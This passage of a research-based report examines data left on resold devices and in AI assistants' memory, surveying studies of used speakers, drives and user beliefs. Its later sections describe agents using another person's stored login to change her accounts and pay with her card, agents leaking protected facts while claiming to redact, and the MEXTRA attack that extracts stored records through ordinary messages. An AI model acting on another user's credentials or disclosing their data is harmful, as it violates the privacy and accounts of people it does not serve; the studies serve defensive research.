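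A colleague of Henderson's bought a used smart-home hub and noticed a stranger's phone among its connections. He reset the hub twice, but the phone stayed connected. The manufacturer's helpline then advised him to reset the hub again, apparently unaware that a reset did not remove users. Digital Trends reports another case in which a family's thermostat setting kept changing because the previous owner of the house was trying to adjust the thermostat in a new home with an app still linked to the old thermostat.

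### How far the remedies go

Giese and Noubir proposed several technical fixes, including using the secure erase commands already in the standard for these memory chips. These commands remove data from the physical memory, but none of the Echo Dots they examined used them. Amazon could add secure erasure to the reset through a software update, though it takes time and stops if the owner unplugs the speaker too early. It also runs only when somebody resets the device. Among the 86 speakers, it could have helped the former owners of 24 at most, and would have done nothing for the owners of the 57 that nobody had reset.

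The researchers preferred encryption, which protects both groups. A reset then only has to destroy the key. If the key is tied to the speaker's main processor, someone who reads only the memory chip gets nothing useful, even without a reset. One vacuum in Giese's 2019 talk already worked much like this, encrypting its data and replacing the keys at each reset.

Even with encryption, a speaker has to unlock its own data when it starts, because nobody wants to enter a PIN every time the power comes back. If its account link is still active, it can answer a stranger just as it answered its former owner. Manufacturers can also implement encryption badly. The Echo Show 15 encrypted its login token but kept the key in the same database, according to Crasselt and Pugliese. Giese and Noubir used a firmware flaw to get into a Xiaomi smart speaker that had encrypted storage.

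Removing the account link prevents the disclosures that encryption cannot stop. Alice can do this from Amazon's website even if she has already sold the speaker or it no longer turns on. Her Wi-Fi password stays on the chip, so she would also need to change it. She may have other links to remove, as the Nest case showed.

A manufacturer can make this step harder to forget. Wink told Digital Trends that nobody could register a used Wink Hub 2 until its previous owner had removed it from their account. This rule protects both the seller and the buyer, but it could leave an honest buyer with a useless device if the seller doesn't respond. That risk seems acceptable for an assistant that holds personal data and can place orders, provided the manufacturer has some way to help these buyers.

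### What has changed since 2021

Amazon reproduced Giese and Noubir's findings and confirmed that they applied to newer models too. In 2021 it told Gizmodo that it was working on "additional mitigations". Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists Echo Dot firmware up to 2 July 2021 as affected and rates the flaw's severity as medium (4.2 out of 10). Amazon does not appear to have announced a fix since then.

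Later tests suggest partial improvement. Crasselt and Pugliese, who used their display until August 2023, found its storage still unencrypted. *Out With the Old, In With the New*, an article the security company Rapid7 updated in January 2025, describes a check of 10 used Echos, most of them sold with dead speakers. Four were still set up for their former owners and held readable Wi-Fi passwords. One owner had used a surname as the network name and a home phone number as the password. The account login data were in encrypted storage, which the article calls harder to get at but not impossible.

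Four in 10 is lower than the 13 out of 13 that Giese and Noubir found among broken Echo Dots. The type of fault could explain the gap, because an Echo with a dead speaker may still turn on and accept a reset, unlike one with a failed power supply. With so few devices, chance could explain it too. The same author buys used devices every year for a training event and says that at least 40 to 50% of them arrive without having been reset.

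The resale marketplace Swappa now requires sellers to reset an Echo, according to its *How do I factory reset my Amazon Echo*. Of the four manufacturers that replied to Liu and colleagues, three promised to act and one declined, partly because its devices were past their support period. Amazon promises at least four years of security updates to people who buy an Echo new from its US store, but anyone who gets one elsewhere, including second-hand buyers, can count on updates only until a date listed for that model.

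*Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* (Loynds, 2026) reports that most known attacks on Alexa devices require physical access or rely on flaws that Amazon has fixed. The need for physical access no longer protects owners once they sell the device. *5 gadgets you should never buy used* (Stegner, 2026) lists smart-home devices among the five.

No published study appears to have examined resold devices that run current language-model assistants. The closest research, *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), examines three programs that run language models on a user's own computer. In its experiment, ten prompts were entered in each program, the computer was shut down normally, and the disk was then searched for the history files. Those were laboratory installations, so the experiment doesn't show how many sellers leave such files behind. However, a chat history on a laptop's disk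 is an ordinary file, so the findings on used drives should apply to it.

When an assistant runs on a company's servers, what a used device gives away depends more on whether it is still linked to the former owner's account. Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option, will send your Echo voice recordings* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Amazon withdrew an option that had let some Echos process voice requests on the device, because its new generative AI features needed the company's servers. If Alice sold such an Echo still linked to her account, a later user who got it online might be able to ask about her deliveries, her calendar and anything the newer Alexa remembered about her. Nobody seems to have tested this on a resold device.

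## Why former owners left their data behind

Alice might leave her records on a speaker because she doesn't care who hears them, or because she thinks they are gone. The speaker is in the same state either way, so researchers can't tell the reason from counts of unreset speakers and readable drives. A few have therefore asked former owners what happened. The answers matter for consent because a company might treat whatever Alice left behind as something she was willing to pass on.

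### Tracing drives back to their owners

When Garfinkel and Shelat published their count of used drives in 2003, they listed nine possible reasons for the leftover data, such as an owner never thinking of the problem or using a tool that doesn't work as advertised. They guessed that the main reason among non-expert users was a lack of training. To check, Garfinkel spent April 2003 to April 2005 tracking down people and organisations whose data was on drives he had bought.

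A count of the e-mail addresses on a drive often pointed to its main user. It was harder to find someone who knew what had happened and would discuss it. Many organisations gave no privacy contact on their websites, so he rang their switchboards and asked for the network security group. Several became helpful only when they heard that he had hundreds or thousands of their customers' card numbers.

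In a 2006 talk, Garfinkel said that he had contacted 20 organisations, but the causes he gave add up to 17. The 20 probably counts drives. His thesis lists 20 drives from 17 owners, because four of them came from one community college. (Its text also mentions 15 interviews covering 19 drives, a small mismatch that he doesn't explain.)

| Cause | Owners | Drives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayed trust | 5 | 8 | A consultant took a car dealership's old computers, and their drives ended up on eBay |
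| Lack of training | 3 | 3 | An electronics manufacturer relied on the FORMAT command |
| Lack of concern | 2 | 2 | A bankrupt software developer sold its computers |
| Unknown | 7 | 7 | A mail-order pharmacy stopped returning calls |

Betrayed trust, which was not among the original nine reasons, means that the owner relied on someone else to clear the machine and they didn't. One drive held the will and detailed financial records of a 50-year-old woman in Kirkland, Washington. Her son, a researcher at a national laboratory, had taken her computer to a shop called PC Recycle and paid it $5 or $10 to recycle the drive. The shop, perhaps taking "recycle" to mean "reuse", sold the drive to another customer for $5.

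The owner of the car dealership lost his family's data, including a mortgage application, the same way. He told Garfinkel he was frustrated that he'd had no way to check whether the consultant had erased anything.

The categories overlap. The Chicago-area bank whose cash-machine drive Garfinkel bought had required its contractor to clear old drives. The contractor passed the requirement on to a subcontractor, but neither contract explained how to clear them. The bank and the contractor knew that FORMAT was inadequate, but the subcontractor didn't. Garfinkel counted this as a lack of training, though the bank had also trusted somebody else to do the job.

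Only two owners, both companies in trouble, said they hadn't cared about leaving their data behind. One of them, a software developer, left a database of 1,240 sales contacts, who may have cared but had no say in the sale.

Garfinkel drew no statistical conclusions because he had picked drives whose owners he could trace. This choice favoured organisations, which made up 15 of the 17 owners. The cause was unknown in seven cases, so a lack of training could still have been the most common reason.

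### Owners' confidence in their own deletion

In their study of USB sticks, Diesburg and colleagues also collected sticks directly from owners. At a university in the American Midwest, the team offered people a new 8 GB stick in exchange for an old one and answers to a short survey. Staff refused to say whether or how to erase the old stick. The team could analyse 126 of the 140 sticks people handed in. About 64% held potentially sensitive data, close to the share among sticks bought online.

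The researchers asked former owners how hard it would be for someone to recover their data. They excluded 36 people who had deleted nothing or hadn't answered, then compared the other 90 answers with what they found on the sticks. Two thirds of those who thought recovery would be "very hard" had used a method that left their data recoverable. One in eight of those who answered "very easy" had made their data impossible to retrieve with recovery software.

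A statistical test found no significant link between confidence and method (χ² = 7.94 with 12 degrees of freedom). The paper gives a p-value of 0.21, but those figures correspond to about 0.79, meaning that if there were no link, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about four times in five. The corrected value supports the paper's conclusion, but the test could easily have missed a modest link because the 90 people were spread over 20 combinations of method and confidence, an average of fewer than five each.

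Some answers suggest confusion about what deletion is. One participant, whose stick held the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets, said their deletion method was to transfer the data to a personal computer. Another claimed to "always care" about deletion but had left a copy of a passport on the stick in case they needed it later, even though they would not get the stick back.

A third participant understood the risk quite well. This person had deleted a tax return, a passport copy and a list of employees' birthdays in the ordinary way, and thought recovering them would be "somewhat easy". The researchers acknowledge that trust in the university may explain why this person handed over the stick anyway. Most participants were aged 18 to 30 and almost half worked or studied in science or engineering, so other sellers may differ.

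### What sellers say they do

*Concerned but Ineffective* (Ceci, Khan and colleagues, 2021) covered phones, computers, tablets, cameras and drives. The team, from the universities of Guelph and Waterloo in Canada, surveyed 131 people who had recently listed something for sale online, then interviewed 35 of them.

Of the 131 respondents, 80 said they had used a factory reset on the last device they disposed of, 33 had deleted files by hand, seven had used a secure erasing tool, and 11 had removed nothing. When rating their concern about a stranger accessing their data, 110 chose one of the top two levels on a five-point scale. Many also doubted their precautions, and 75 thought it extremely likely that an expert could still recover something.

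How sellers erased their data depended on the device. In the interviews, 14 of the 15 people who had sold a phone had reset it, while 8 of the 15 who had sold a computer had deleted their files by hand. Five of those eight knew of no better way. The Windows prompt for emptying the recycle bin added to the confusion because it uses the phrase "permanently delete", which at least one participant took literally.

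Deleting by hand also depends on remembering everything. Seven participants forgot data held inside applications, such as browsing histories and saved passwords.

Others had practical reasons. Five chose a weaker method because a thorough one took too long. Two complained that wiping the disk would leave them with a computer that didn't start and would be hard to sell. Six got rid of broken devices without trying to erase them, and one man threw out a pile of his family's old phones because their batteries were dead and his wife wanted the space.

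Seven participants relied on a shop to erase the devices they returned. One of them traded in an iPhone without erasing it because the shop said it wiped trade-ins. The same person had bought an open-box laptop from a major retailer and found a stranger's photos on it, with the stranger's cloud storage account still logged in. Twelve of the 35 participants had found a previous owner's data on a device they bought.

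Ceci and colleagues found support for most of the nine reasons on the 2003 list, but no sign that people fail to think about the problem. Publicity since then may have made people more aware of it, but someone who had never thought about it might not admit that to a researcher.

The team relied on self-reports and did not examine any devices. Only 8% of its respondents said they had removed nothing from their last device, whereas Giese and Noubir found that two thirds of the used Echo Dots they examined had never been reset. People may forget about speakers more often than phones, or they may overstate how careful they are.

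### What buyers do with the data

How much leftover data exposes a seller depends partly on the buyer. *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka et al., 2024) surveyed 46 buyers of used drives, USB sticks or memory cards, in collaboration with Switzerland's largest online resale platform. Nearly a third had never checked for old data, 70% had formatted the device, and none appeared to have used forensic tools.

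Most leftover files probably go unread, at least by honest buyers. Dishonest buyers are unlikely to admit snooping in a survey, and 46 respondents are too few to reveal rare cases. Some honest buyers might still keep what they found, since 15% said they would keep financial data. Formatting also leaves much of the data in place for whoever gets the device next.

### What users think an assistant remembers

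People who sell a drive know that it stores files. Many users of an AI assistant are less sure what it stores, or whether it stores anything. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical term for this kind of memory lookup.)

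Some participants thought memory lasted only for one chat window. Others thought their conversations became part of the model's training data. A third group came closer to how memory actually works, saying that the system picks out or summarises points to save. Several admitted they didn't know, and one had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. Most participants were young, well-educated students, so the general public may be no better informed.

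The belief that information stays within one chat matters most at a handover, because someone who holds it doesn't think there is anything to delete. This belief may be common, since *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of around 180,000 ChatGPT conversations, cites earlier research in which most users assumed it about sensitive information they had shared.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who made the opposite mistake and expected a model to recall earlier sessions when it could not. One asked for a reminder of some instructions, and the model replied that it retained nothing between interactions. A user who concluded from this that AI assistants keep nothing would be wrong about one with persistent memory.

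Users know even less about deletion. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 18 women about seeking sexual and reproductive health information. Their ideas for deleting data included closing the browser and telling the chatbot to delete it, though the woman who suggested telling the chatbot doubted it would work. According to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), asking ChatGPT to forget something does not remove it.

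Fifteen of the 18 women believed the company would probably keep copies whatever they did. One of the people Zhang's team interviewed suspected the same of ChatGPT's database, and *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes a user who was convinced that ChatGPT hides deleted conversations instead of erasing them. Garfinkel and Shelat's list of reasons included "despair", where an owner knows about the problem but thinks nobody can solve it. Users who believe the delete button does nothing have little reason to press it, even if they want the data gone.

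People can also tell an assistant something without wanting it to remember. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 American users who had shared something with an AI and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the information into 15 kinds, some of which, such as accounts of emotionally vulnerable experiences, are not on the usual lists of sensitive data. The survey included only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so it cannot show how common that wish is.

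ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer private modes that keep a chat out of memory, but Xu and colleagues point out that users must choose them before the conversation starts. The team built an alternative that lets users name categories of information the assistant should never store. The 15 people who tried it found it clearer and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards.

Users often did not choose to create the memories. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) names seven assistants with long-term memory, and in six of them it is on by default. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries in the sample without a detected command from the user. The study detected commands by looking for explicit phrases, so it may have missed some indirect requests, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

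### Is leaving data behind a form of agreement?

Suppose that Alice sells an assistant without clearing it. What this reveals about her wishes depends on how often people who would object do the same thing. Let A mean that she would agree to the reuse of her data, and L that she left it behind. Then:

odds(A given L) = odds(A) × P(L given A) / P(L given not A)

Suppose one owner in five would agree. If 90% of the owners who would agree leave their data behind, but only 5% of those who would object do, then knowing that Alice left hers behind raises the chance that she would agree from 20% to 82%. If 60% of those who would object also leave theirs behind, the chance rises only to 27%.

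These percentages are invented, but the second case looks more realistic. Ceci's respondents were mostly worried about their data, but a quarter of them had still used an insecure method. In the USB study, people who felt sure their data was gone were often wrong. Garfinkel found owners who had hired someone else to deal with the machine.

People who sell their old devices may be more relaxed about privacy, on average, than those who keep them. Of the 95 people in Ceci's survey who had kept an old device, 33 did so mainly for privacy, so the most cautious owners may never sell. A few interviewees deleted little or nothing before giving a computer to a friend or relative, because they trusted that person. But trusting a brother not to read old files doesn't mean agreeing that an assistant may use them to answer his questions. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues also note that, in Switzerland,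 selling a device generally doesn't transfer rights over the data left on it.

A failed attempt to delete data is much better evidence of what someone wants. If Alice erased her budgeting chats but missed the routine based on them, she almost certainly didn't mean to leave the routine to Bob. The company should treat her attempt as a refusal, even though some of her data remains.

The assistant could also ask Alice what to keep. Some of the users Zhang's team interviewed wanted to approve each memory before the assistant saved it, but Zhang and colleagues warn that more choices can tire people out. Garfinkel's thesis cites a 1983 observation by the design researcher Donald Norman that people who routinely confirm a command soon do so automatically. By the hundredth prompt, a yes from Alice might be little better evidence of her wishes than silence. If the assistant asked her only once, when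 she handed it over, and listed what it would keep, she would be less likely to answer by habit.

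## Experiments on private facts and logins reaching a later user

If nobody asks Alice what to keep, the assistant may still have its memories of her when it starts serving Bob. Researchers have begun to test what an agent then does with them. The most detailed experiments concern logins, which are especially risky to leave behind because an agent can use them to act. If Bob asks to change his flight and the agent finds Alice's airline password in its memory, it could log in as Alice and change her flight, even with no attacker involved. Computer scientists call a program that uses one person's authority on behalf of another a confused deputy.

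### From a stored login to a changed account

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, divide this mistake into three events. Exposure (E) means that another user's login reaches the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. Behaviour (B) means that the agent does something in an app while logged in as that other person. State (S) means that the other person's account has changed by the end of the run. The chance of a changed account is then:

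Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B]

The vertical bar means "given that". Pr[E] depends on how the software stores and looks up memories. Pr[B | E] depends on the model and the memory's wording, and Pr[S | B] depends largely on the task.

The formula is exact under two assumptions. First, an agent can enter another person's account only with a login from its prompt, so B never happens without E. Second, a person's data changes only when someone is logged in as that person, so S never happens without B. All three events must therefore have happened for every changed account.

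Both assumptions held in AppWorld, the team's simulated set of apps, where an agent can log into and modify the accounts of 99 invented users. None of 500 runs without memory entered another person's account, and none of 675 audited runs changed another person's account without logging into it. The second assumption often fails in real apps. If Alice and Bob share a calendar, Bob's agent can delete Alice's appointment without logging in as her, and the formula does not count that harm.

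S also leaves out some harm from misused logins. The team compared the other person's data before and after each run, so S would not include a run in which the agent read all of Alice's e-mail but changed nothing.

### Exposure was common, misuse was rare

To measure exposure, the team put all 763 logins from the 99 users' histories into one store. For each of 414 tasks, the software retrieved the five notes that best matched the request. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, those notes included another user's login. The team repeated the count with 54 combinations of note wording, search query, search method and number of notes. Exposure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only a separate store for each user eliminated it.

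Yet agents seldom used what they were shown. On 60 tasks with notes retrieved from the pooled store, DeepSeek Flash never used another person's login when the notes described past sessions, but it did in three runs when they were worded as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 tried 30 of those tasks with the second wording and never used another person's login. When a language model wrote the notes, neither agent misused a login in 60 runs, although the retrieved notes included someone else's password on 57 of the tasks.

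These results are only partly reassuring, because zero failures in 60 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. A service with millions of sessions could have many failures even at a much lower rate.

The team found a similar pattern in a simulated online shop. The five retrieved notes included another customer's record on 86 of 115 tasks, but the agent reached another customer's data on only one, the same number as without memory. Agents in that shop must verify a customer's identity before acting, which AppWorld does not require.

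### When agents did use the wrong login

The team then designed a stress test to make misuse likely. Each memory held the later user's correct logins for two to six apps, but with one replaced by another person's working login. In a heading, the researchers described the list as logins from the user's own earlier sessions that the agent could use directly. The only warning sign was that one username did not match the name of the person asking. The agent could still look up the right password elsewhere in AppWorld.

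Seven models each attempted 35 tasks. Without memory, no model entered the wrong account. With the altered list, each model entered the wrong account in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15.

DeepSeek misused the login in 31 runs and changed the other account in 10. The researchers had put the foreign login in every prompt, so exposure was certain:

- Pr[E] = 1
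- Pr[B | E] = 31/35 ≈ 0.89
- Pr[S | B] = 10/31 ≈ 0.32
- Pr[S] = 1 × 31/35 × 10/31 = 10/35 ≈ 0.29

The 84.7% from the pooled store cannot replace the 1 to give a 24% chance of a changed account, because it is a share of apps and the other two figures are shares of runs. In addition, the 0.89 comes from memories that the researchers had altered to contain one wrong login and no right one. With ordinary retrieval from the pooled store, DeepSeek misused a login in at most 5% of runs, whether or not it then changed anything.

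Small changes to the memory greatly changed how often the models misused a login. When the researchers put the user's own login back beside the foreign one, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet. When they offered three foreign logins instead of one, it fell to 10 for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet. They also tested notes from the pooled store, reworded as the user's own records. DeepSeek misused a login in 8 of 60 runs when it saw five of these notes, and in 34 to 36 when it saw only the best match.

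So and colleagues say that the stress test does not estimate how often misuse happens in practice, and that an agent using a record presented as the user's own is arguably following instructions. But a handover could create similar conditions. An assistant that has served only Alice may hold one login for each app, saved as "the user's" login. When Bob takes over, the assistant has her logins but not his. The team did not test a handover, so it is unclear whether agents would behave the same way.

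### Naming the owner

The researchers next tested whether it helps to say whose login it is. They wrote pairs of notes about past sessions that were identical except that one note in each pair named the person the agent had been serving. Across 305 pairs of runs, misuse occurred in 92 runs without the name and in one run with it.

Misuse started out less common here than in the stress test because these notes described past sessions instead of listing the user's own logins. Three of the models (GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7) hardly ever misused either version, so the evidence comes from the other four, for which misuse fell from 91 of 200 runs to one.

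The table shows how many of the 35 runs ended in misuse for each wording, with a separate column for changed accounts.

| Model | List, no owner | Accounts changed (same list) | List, owner tag at end of line | Tag plus warning | Session note, no owner | Session note, owner named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 10 | 23 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 15 | 28 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
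| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 13 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 14 | 28 | 23 | 18 | 0 |

To check whether the models had simply noticed when a name didn't match an e-mail address, the team used tasks in which every username was a phone number. DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused the unnamed notes in 17 of 35 runs and the named notes in none.

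A tag at the end of the line worked much less well. In one run, a user called Andrew Brown asked for earbuds, and the Amazon login in DeepSeek's memory was tagged with the name Katie Simpson. The agent logged in as her, paid with her saved card and had the earbuds sent to her address. The run passed all nine tests in AppWorld's official check. DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 passed that check in 29 runs while using somebody else's account, so a developer who measures only whether tasks succeed would miss the problem.

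Putting the name at the start of the line cut misuse to 4 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet, so its position may matter. But the wordings also differed in grammar, and the team could not tell which difference was responsible. A general instruction to use a stored login only if it belonged to the person asking was also much less effective than naming the owner in a session note. When tested on the list without owners, it reduced misuse from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek, from 28 to 18 for GPT-5.4 and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

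A label helps only if it is correct. When the researchers wrote the later user's name on every login, including the foreign one, DeepSeek misused the foreign login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. With the wrong name at the start of each line of the list, the figures were 32 and 30, about the same as with no label. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend taking the owner's name from the authenticated session when the software saves the note. Guessing the name later is unreliable. A language model with a list of all the users could identify the owners of 69% of unnamed notes, but of none where the username was a phone number.

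The agent also has to know who its current user is. AppWorld states the user's name before each task. When the researchers removed that line, agents misused named notes in 9 of 95 runs, compared with 1 of 390 when it was present.

A correctly labeled note still puts the password in the prompt. In 3 of 105 runs with named notes, the agent first tried to log in with the later user's username and the other person's password. The login failed, but the agent had already sent that password to the service.

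The team chose owner names as its main hypothesis after collecting most of the data, so it calls the finding exploratory. Later tests support it, as agents misused no logins in 720 further runs where the note named the foreign login's owner. The researchers ran all the experiments in AppWorld, mostly with notes they had written from templates, which are less messy than real memories.

When memory held only the user's own logins, agents with named session notes completed three to five fewer of the 35 tasks than agents with no memory. No way of storing the logins improved success, because an agent could always look up the password. A developer could therefore keep passwords out of memory altogether in AppWorld without reducing task success.

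### Private facts

An agent can harm Alice more easily with a private fact than with a login, because telling Bob about her medication harms her even if no account changes. *GateMem* (2026) tests how well agents keep such facts from the wrong people. Its 91 invented histories are set in clinics, offices, schools and households, and each involves about 13 people on average. The test includes 727 requests for information that the person asking is allowed to have only in part or not at all.

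When GPT-5.4 could read the whole history, it mishandled 10.4% of these requests in the medical histories and 33.9% in the office ones. Every protected fact is then already in the prompt, so it stays private only if the model withholds it. The figures are an upper limit on disclosure, because they include some replies that revealed nothing but were not the kind of refusal the test required.

Adding access rules to the retrieval step reduced violations in some cases but made the agent less useful. In the medical histories, GPT-5.4's violation rate fell from 25.0% with ordinary retrieval to 10.9%, but the share of legitimate requests it answered correctly also fell, from 64.8% to 37.1%. The rules did not always reduce violations. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the household histories, the rate was 19.0% without them and 19.6% with them.

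Blunt requests caused fewer of the medical failures than indirect ones. In one example, a patient's relative asked whether a chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. The agent classified its reply as redacted, but the reply confirmed that it was the infection chart.

Another approach is to keep private facts out of shared memory when the software first writes it. *Who Remembers What?* splits each session's record into a reusable part and a protected part, and gives each to a separate writer. The writer that produces shared lessons never receives the protected part. To test this, the researchers hid invented private facts in agents' working folders, for example in a half-completed loan application. Because people disagree about what is private, they used survey answers to decide which facts each invented user considered private.

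In at most 0.02% of their checks, the researchers found one of these private facts in memory that other users could read. This rate depends on how well the software splits the record. It also covers only what the system stored, so it can't be compared directly with *GateMem*'s figures for what agents said.

### Deliberate questioning

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) considers someone who deliberately tries to get at records like Alice's, using only ordinary messages to the agent. The researchers called their method MEXTRA and tested it on two GPT-4o agents, one for hospital records and one for online shopping, each with 200 earlier requests in its memory. With 30 attempts, they recovered 50 of the requests from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

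The requests came from research datasets, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the results are limited evidence about current products. But the weakness doesn't depend on one model. These agents load similar past requests into the prompt as examples, and an agent can repeat whatever is in its prompt. Agents with larger memories revealed more requests, though not in proportion. With 500 stored requests instead of 200, the hospital agent revealed 59. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 successor called ADAM, which adapts its questions to the answers it has already received.

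Owner labels may offer little protection here. The agents in So and colleagues' tests of these labels were trying to do an honest job for the right person. A label with Alice's name might even help someone who wants to know about Alice.

### Checking who is present before loading memory

A more dependable defence is to keep Alice's records out of the prompt. According to Lin and colleagues, *MemLeak* (Mudgal and colleagues, 2026) traced leaks between users to a pooled search that returned other people's entries. In tests with invented users, any one of three measures could block the leak: giving each user a separate part of the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result before passing it to the model.

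Ownership is a crude test when people talk in groups. Carol might tell an agent one thing in private and another in a group chat, and a label with her name would not distinguish them. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes recording who was present. If A is the set of people in the conversation where the agent learned a fact, and V is the set of people in the current conversation, the software may load the fact only if:

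V ⊆ A

The software can load a private fact only if everyone now present was there when the agent learned it. Suppose Alice owns the agent and mentions her door code in a chat with Carol. The software can load the code when Alice is alone or talking to Carol, but not once Bob joins them. If it can't tell who is present, it assumes anyone might be and loads only public facts.

No forbidden fact reached the prompt in any of 79 invented scenarios, and the software fell back on public facts in all 16 where it was meant to. Liu acknowledges that the absence of leaks follows from the rule itself, so the test mainly shows that the software applies the rule correctly. It doesn't show how the system would perform with real users, or with a messaging service that reports the wrong participants.

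Every route from memory to the prompt needs the same check. Liu's system had three kinds of store, and each had to apply the check at a different point. Summaries of what the agent knew about a person were a particular problem because they could combine facts from several conversations without recording the source of each, so the software withheld them from everyone except the owner.

The rule also blocks some harmless uses. If Bob and Carol had each learned the door code from Alice in separate chats, the agent still could not load it when both of them were present. Liu accepts this because relaxing the rule would require the software to guess who knows what.

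### Comparing the defences

Storing each user's records separately and checking records before loading them can keep a former user's records out of a later user's prompt. Labels, warnings and instructions leave the records in the prompt, so they work only if the model ignores those records.

| Defence | Can another user's record still reach the prompt? | Test result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
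| Separate store for each user | No | Exposure fell to zero in the count by So and colleagues | Users cannot benefit from each other's lessons |
| Check on owner or audience before loading | Not if the labels are right and the check covers every route | No forbidden facts in 79 scenarios in Liu | Blocks some permitted uses |
| Access rules added to retrieval | Apparently, since violations continued | Violations fell from 25.0% to 10.9% in one case in *GateMem* | Fewer correct answers to legitimate requests |
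| Owner named in the note | Yes | Misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 runs in So and colleagues | A wrong name restores much of the misuse |
| Tag at end of line, or general instruction | Yes | Results varied widely between models in So and colleagues | Some models mostly ignore it |

Separate stores or a check before loading should come first, and So and colleagues recommend owner labels as a second layer in case something gets through. Filters also need good labels. When the team had a language model guess who owned each note and removed those that weren't the current user's, misuse fell from 35 of 60 runs to none. But the filter left memory empty on 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks, because most of the retrieved notes belonged to other people.

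All these defences depend on the software being able to tell Alice and Bob apart. If Bob uses a resold speaker that is still linked to Alice's account, or logs in with a password he inherited from her, the software may treat him as Alice. It would then open her store, pass him through the ownership check and show the model a label that appears to match. In Liu's system, Alice belongs to every audience because she is the owner, so if Bob took over that role and her memory remained, he could see everything. To protect her, the software would have to recognise that a different person had taken over, and lock or delete her memory before answering his first question.

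## Experiments on habits and general lessons carried to a later user

Deleting the assistant's memory of Alice before Bob's first question would protect her door code, but it would also delete useful lessons the assistant had learned while serving her, such as how to get an expense form to accept a date. To keep those lessons, a company has to separate them from Alice's habits. This is harder than spotting another user's login, because the username may show that the login isn't Bob's, but nothing in an instruction to round costs to the nearest ten dollars identifies who gave it.

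Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested what happens when an agent stores one person's way of working and then serves someone else. Each former user gave an instruction that made sense for their own job, and the agent later applied it to someone who had not asked for it.

### "Last year" for three users

In one of the paper's examples, an agent answers questions about a hospital database. Carol asks how many patients there were last year. The agent takes this to mean the last calendar year and answers 0, which is correct. Alice then asks the same question but adds that she means the past 12 months. The agent answers 2, which is correct for her. (Both answers can be right if, say, the two patients arrived this January.) The agent saves its exchange with Alice.

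Bob now asks the question exactly as Carol did. The agent finds the exchange with Alice, uses her definition and answers 2. Bob meant the calendar year, so the answer is wrong, and he can't tell from it that the definition came from someone else.

To measure such errors, the researchers gave the agent each later user's task under two conditions. In the notation introduced earlier, M is the store before Alice's exchange and M′ is the store after it. The comparison is between two actions:

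a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

a′ = π(x, R(M′, x), g)

The request x, the goals g and the model π stay the same, so any difference between a and a′ is almost certainly due to Alice's exchange. The team used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the exchange. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which adding the exchange changed the outcome.

### Habits of meaning, calculation and procedure

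Yang and colleagues describe three types of contamination. In semantic contamination, the agent inherits an earlier user's interpretation of a phrase, such as "last year". In transformation contamination, it inherits a way of processing or presenting data. One test user, much like Alice, wanted hospital costs rounded to the nearest dollar. In procedural contamination, it inherits a way of doing the work. Another test user wanted a ranking of the most common medical procedures that counted each patient only once, and the agent counted the same way for a later user who wanted every procedure included.

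The team wrote 34 such habits, paired each with up to three later tasks, and ran each pair three times. Eleven concerned MIMIC-III and 14 concerned eICU, two databases of intensive-care records. The agent for these databases writes code to answer each question, then stores the question and the code together. The other nine habits concerned a simulated workspace in the messaging service Slack, where the agent can see everyone's earlier conversations.

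The table shows the contamination rate with unedited entries, followed by the rate when the team cleaned the entries before storing them.

| Type of habit | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 59.3% → 28% | 88.9% → 63% | 83.3% → 0% |
| Data transformation | 68.9% → 47% | 66.7% → 7% | 20.0% → 7% |
| Procedure | 44.4% → 41% | 63.6% → 50% | 66.7% → 7% |
| All | 59.6% → 41% | 70.7% → 33% | 57.4% → 6% |

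Data transformation did less damage in Slack because most of those habits concerned the format of a message, which rarely makes it wrong.

On eICU, 98% of the failures with unedited entries were wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of failures, because that database has a more complicated structure and code copied from an earlier user was more likely to break. Bob would notice a missing answer, but a wrong total on his expense claim could go unnoticed until someone checked the receipts.

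### What the rates leave open

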